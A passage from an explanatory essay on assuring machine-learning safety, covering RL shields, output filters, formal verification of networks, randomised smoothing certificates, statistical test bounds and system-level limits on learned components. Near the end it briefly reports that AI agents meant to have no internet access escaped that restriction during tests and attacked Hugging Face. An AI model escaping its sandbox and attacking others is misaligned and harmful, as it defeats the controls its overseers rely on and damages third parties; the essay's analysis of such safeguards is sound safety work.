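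Equal error rates do not fit this form because they depend on many applicants and on who would have repaid, and the layer has information about neither when it processes one application. A lender can use past records to adjust the approval cutoff for each group after training, but this can only estimate the error rates for new applicants, not guarantee that they will be equal. Resistance to small changes does not fit either, because checking it requires comparing the outputs for different inputs. An output can also satisfy a rule and still be wrong. For example, the layer would accept 0.75 for "red" when the light is green.

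### Filters that replace forbidden actions

A shield is a filter between a learned controller and the world. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the controller proposes an action, and the shield allows it, rejects it or replaces it with a safe one. The shield can also work during training, so that the agent can learn to avoid crashes without having to crash.

To judge an action, the shield needs a model of the world that gives the possible states and the probability of each next state, but it doesn't need the reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that crosses a slippery floor near lava. The software computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, which keeps the agent some distance from the lava. Shielded agents had few violations and earned high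 rewards early in training. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

A threshold on the risk of each action still lets risk build up over the whole trip. If an agent takes 100 actions that each carry a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one accident is about 63 per cent. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent per action, it could still be nearly 10 per cent.

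Min and Azizan's experiment with a simulated wheeled robot shows the drawbacks a filter can have. The robot had to reach a target without hitting either of two obstacles. The safety rule limited its speed towards an obstacle in proportion to the remaining distance, so it could never reach one. For instance, if the limit was 10 metres per second from 10 metres away, it would be 1 metre per second from 1 metre away. At every moment, the filter replaced the command from a conventional controller that ignored obstacles with the closest command that obeyed the rule. The cost in the table rises with the robot's distance from the target and its use of the controls.

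| Method | Cost | Largest violation of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 422 | 158 |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 |
| Conventional controller with filter | 948 | 0 |

The filter and HardNet both kept the robot safe, but the filter's cost was almost twice as high because it stayed close to a controller that had not planned for obstacles, while HardNet learned whole routes with the safety rule in force. The filter might have done better with a learned controller than with the conventional one. The penalised network broke the safety rule but did not necessarily hit anything, because the rule was stricter than avoiding contact.

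Both safe methods relied on exact equations for the robot's movement, but nobody has such equations for pedestrians. In Tempe, a shield that relied on the car's own predictions would have let the car drive on until about a second and a half before the impact, because the software did not predict until then that the woman would be in the way.

Researchers have tried learning the shield's model from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 21 configurations, with 100 runs of each. In most environments, agents with the learned shield committed about as many violations as agents with a shield built on the true model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for sampling error, so the shield is correct with a confidence level the developer chooses. But the agent still has to collect the data for the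 model, and a shield cannot block a danger that is missing from its model.

### Proofs about a trained network

Formal verification tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a property for every input in a specified set. A typical property is that the network's label for a particular photograph stays the same whenever each colour value changes by at most $\epsilon$.

Verification tools commonly calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take, layer by layer. Suppose the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the output is $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so this calculation shows only that the output is at most 2. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is zero or positive, the second term is zero, and if $x$ is negative, the first term is zero. The output is at most 1 in both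 cases, which proves the requirement. In a large network, thousands of such terms may need splitting, and each split can double the number of cases.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how current verification tools performed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Some tasks involve small networks, with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The properties to be checked cover whole ranges of flight situations. Three tools settled all 186 of these tasks, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

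The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties allowed changes to between one pixel and the whole picture. But the tool proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers, a newer type of network, although these had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The task's designers had left out both photographs that were easy to prove and those on which an attack succeeded, so the share is weak evidence about typical photographs. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a proof is.

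Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. It also gave ten answers on other tasks that the organisers counted as incorrect. Verification tools have bugs too, and the organisers could not check reported proofs directly. They could refute one only if another tool found a counterexample. The calculations also often assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network gets right and for which a tool has also proved that no allowed change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give these results, in per cent, for networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier:

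| Collection | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2 | 35.5 |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 41.2 | 27.8 |

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench got 75.3 per cent right under attack at 8/255 and 93.6 per cent without an attack. The 75.3 per cent is an upper limit on robust accuracy, while the 35.5 per cent in the table is a lower limit. The tool ran out of time on only 1.3 per cent of the pictures for the table's network, so that network's true robust accuracy cannot be above 36.8 per cent. The low figure therefore reflects the network's weakness more than the tool's. Developers currently have to give up a lot of accuracy to get a network they can prove this much about.

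Each of these proofs covers one image and small variations of it. No one can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so no tool can prove that a network detects every pedestrian. The share of test images for which a proof succeeds only estimates the share for new images.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker kind of certificate, but it uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks that are too complicated for a proof. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often the network gives each label.

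Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. *RRISE* (2026) recounts a theorem by Cohen and others from 2019, which says that if $p$ is above one half, no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squares. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is about 0.32. An attacker could spend this on one colour value or spread it over all 3,072 values of a small photograph, which would allow about one and a half brightness steps each. Changing every value by 8/255 would have a size of about 1.74, far outside the certificate.

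The certificate is probabilistic because the computer has to estimate $p$ from a sample. It uses a cautious estimate, so the certificate has only a small probability, chosen by the developer, of being wrong. Cohen and others used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each large photograph. Certifying 50,000 photographs took over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photograph, which is much too slow for a moving car. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is almost ten times as fast.

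Certified accuracy falls as the allowed change grows. For handwritten digits with noise of $\sigma=0.25$, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that standard smoothing has a certified accuracy of 96.6 per cent when no change is allowed, which is close to ordinary accuracy. This falls to 85.6 per cent for changes of up to 0.5, 69.0 per cent for 0.75 and zero for 1.0. More noise allows certificates to cover larger changes but hides more of the picture. Better training helps a lot, as one method in the same comparison still has 96.0 per cent at 0.75.

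Smoothing an ordinary network usually fails because the network has never learned to classify noisy pictures. For one version of the method on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists a certified accuracy of 69.8 per cent after training with noise and 10.2 per cent without it, about the same as guessing. A developer who wants this certificate therefore usually has to train the network with noise. Alternatively, the developer can remove the noise before classification, as *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does with an image generator.

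### What a clean test record shows

For most systems, the National Academies conclude, verification has to rely on testing. Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of cases. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such luck would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

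This is why a developer needs about 30,000 trips without a crash to show that a system meets a limit of one crash in 10,000 trips. If one crash occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 trips in total. For the limit of $10^{-9}$ that standards set for critical software, the number required without a failure is three billion.

The system also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would need a failure rate of about one in 585,000.

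Testing can check average requirements such as equal error rates, which an output layer or a proof about one photograph can't, and it doesn't matter how the system works inside. But the bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the conditions of use. Suppose a car fails on one in 100 snowy trips and on no other trips. If one trip in 200 is snowy, its overall failure rate is one in 20,000. In a winter when one trip in five is snowy, the same car's failure rate is one in 500, or 20 times the limit. A software update also changes the system the developer tested, so the old trials are weaker evidence about the new version.

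The bound doesn't hold against an attacker, who doesn't pick inputs at random. A classifier that fails on one picture in a million has a 97 per cent chance of passing 30,000 random trials, but an attacker who finds a picture it fails on can use that picture every time. More random trials would hardly help, so testers have to search for failures as an attacker would.

### How much of safety has to be learned

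Many safety engineers would say that this relies too much on the model. *Safety* argues that a model by itself cannot be unsafe, because harm arises only when a system or a person acts on the model's output. Developers should expect the model to make mistakes and design the rest of the system to limit the damage. They can let people undo actions, keep a human in charge of risky ones, or set limits outside the model. For example, a lender could let its model approve small loans but send large ones to an employee. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* takes the same approach, requiring the learned component to satisfy only the safety requirements that the designers have allocated to it.

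Independent backups can make a system more reliable than any single component. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in 10,000. But if the radar also misses half of the people the camera misses, perhaps because of heavy rain, both miss one in 200. The benefit therefore depends mostly on whether the components fail for different reasons, which is hard to establish without many failures to study.

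The opposing view is that modern systems are too large and opaque for outside checks to guarantee their behaviour. The biggest network in the verification competition had 138 million parameters, while a language model with 13 billion is small by current standards. An agent that writes its own programs can take so many actions that nobody could list the forbidden ones, and the same action, such as deleting files, may be routine in one task and disastrous in another. A filter that can distinguish these cases is likely to be another learned model with its own errors, like the component that checks whether a car is within its intended conditions.

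This objection is strong against filters that have to interpret what a model is doing, but weaker against limits that need no interpretation. An assistant without access to a bank account cannot transfer money, however large its network is and whatever an attacker has told it to do. Such limits can still fail if they are poorly enforced. OpenAI meant its agents to have no internet access during the July tests, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face. Engineers can test and repair that kind of barrier without understanding the model behind it.

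Checking a model's output against a requirement depends on whether something other than the model can measure the relevant quantity in time. A speedometer and a simple program can enforce a speed limit on any driving agent. A rule about pedestrians needs a component that recognises pedestrians, and at present that component has to learn to do so from examples.
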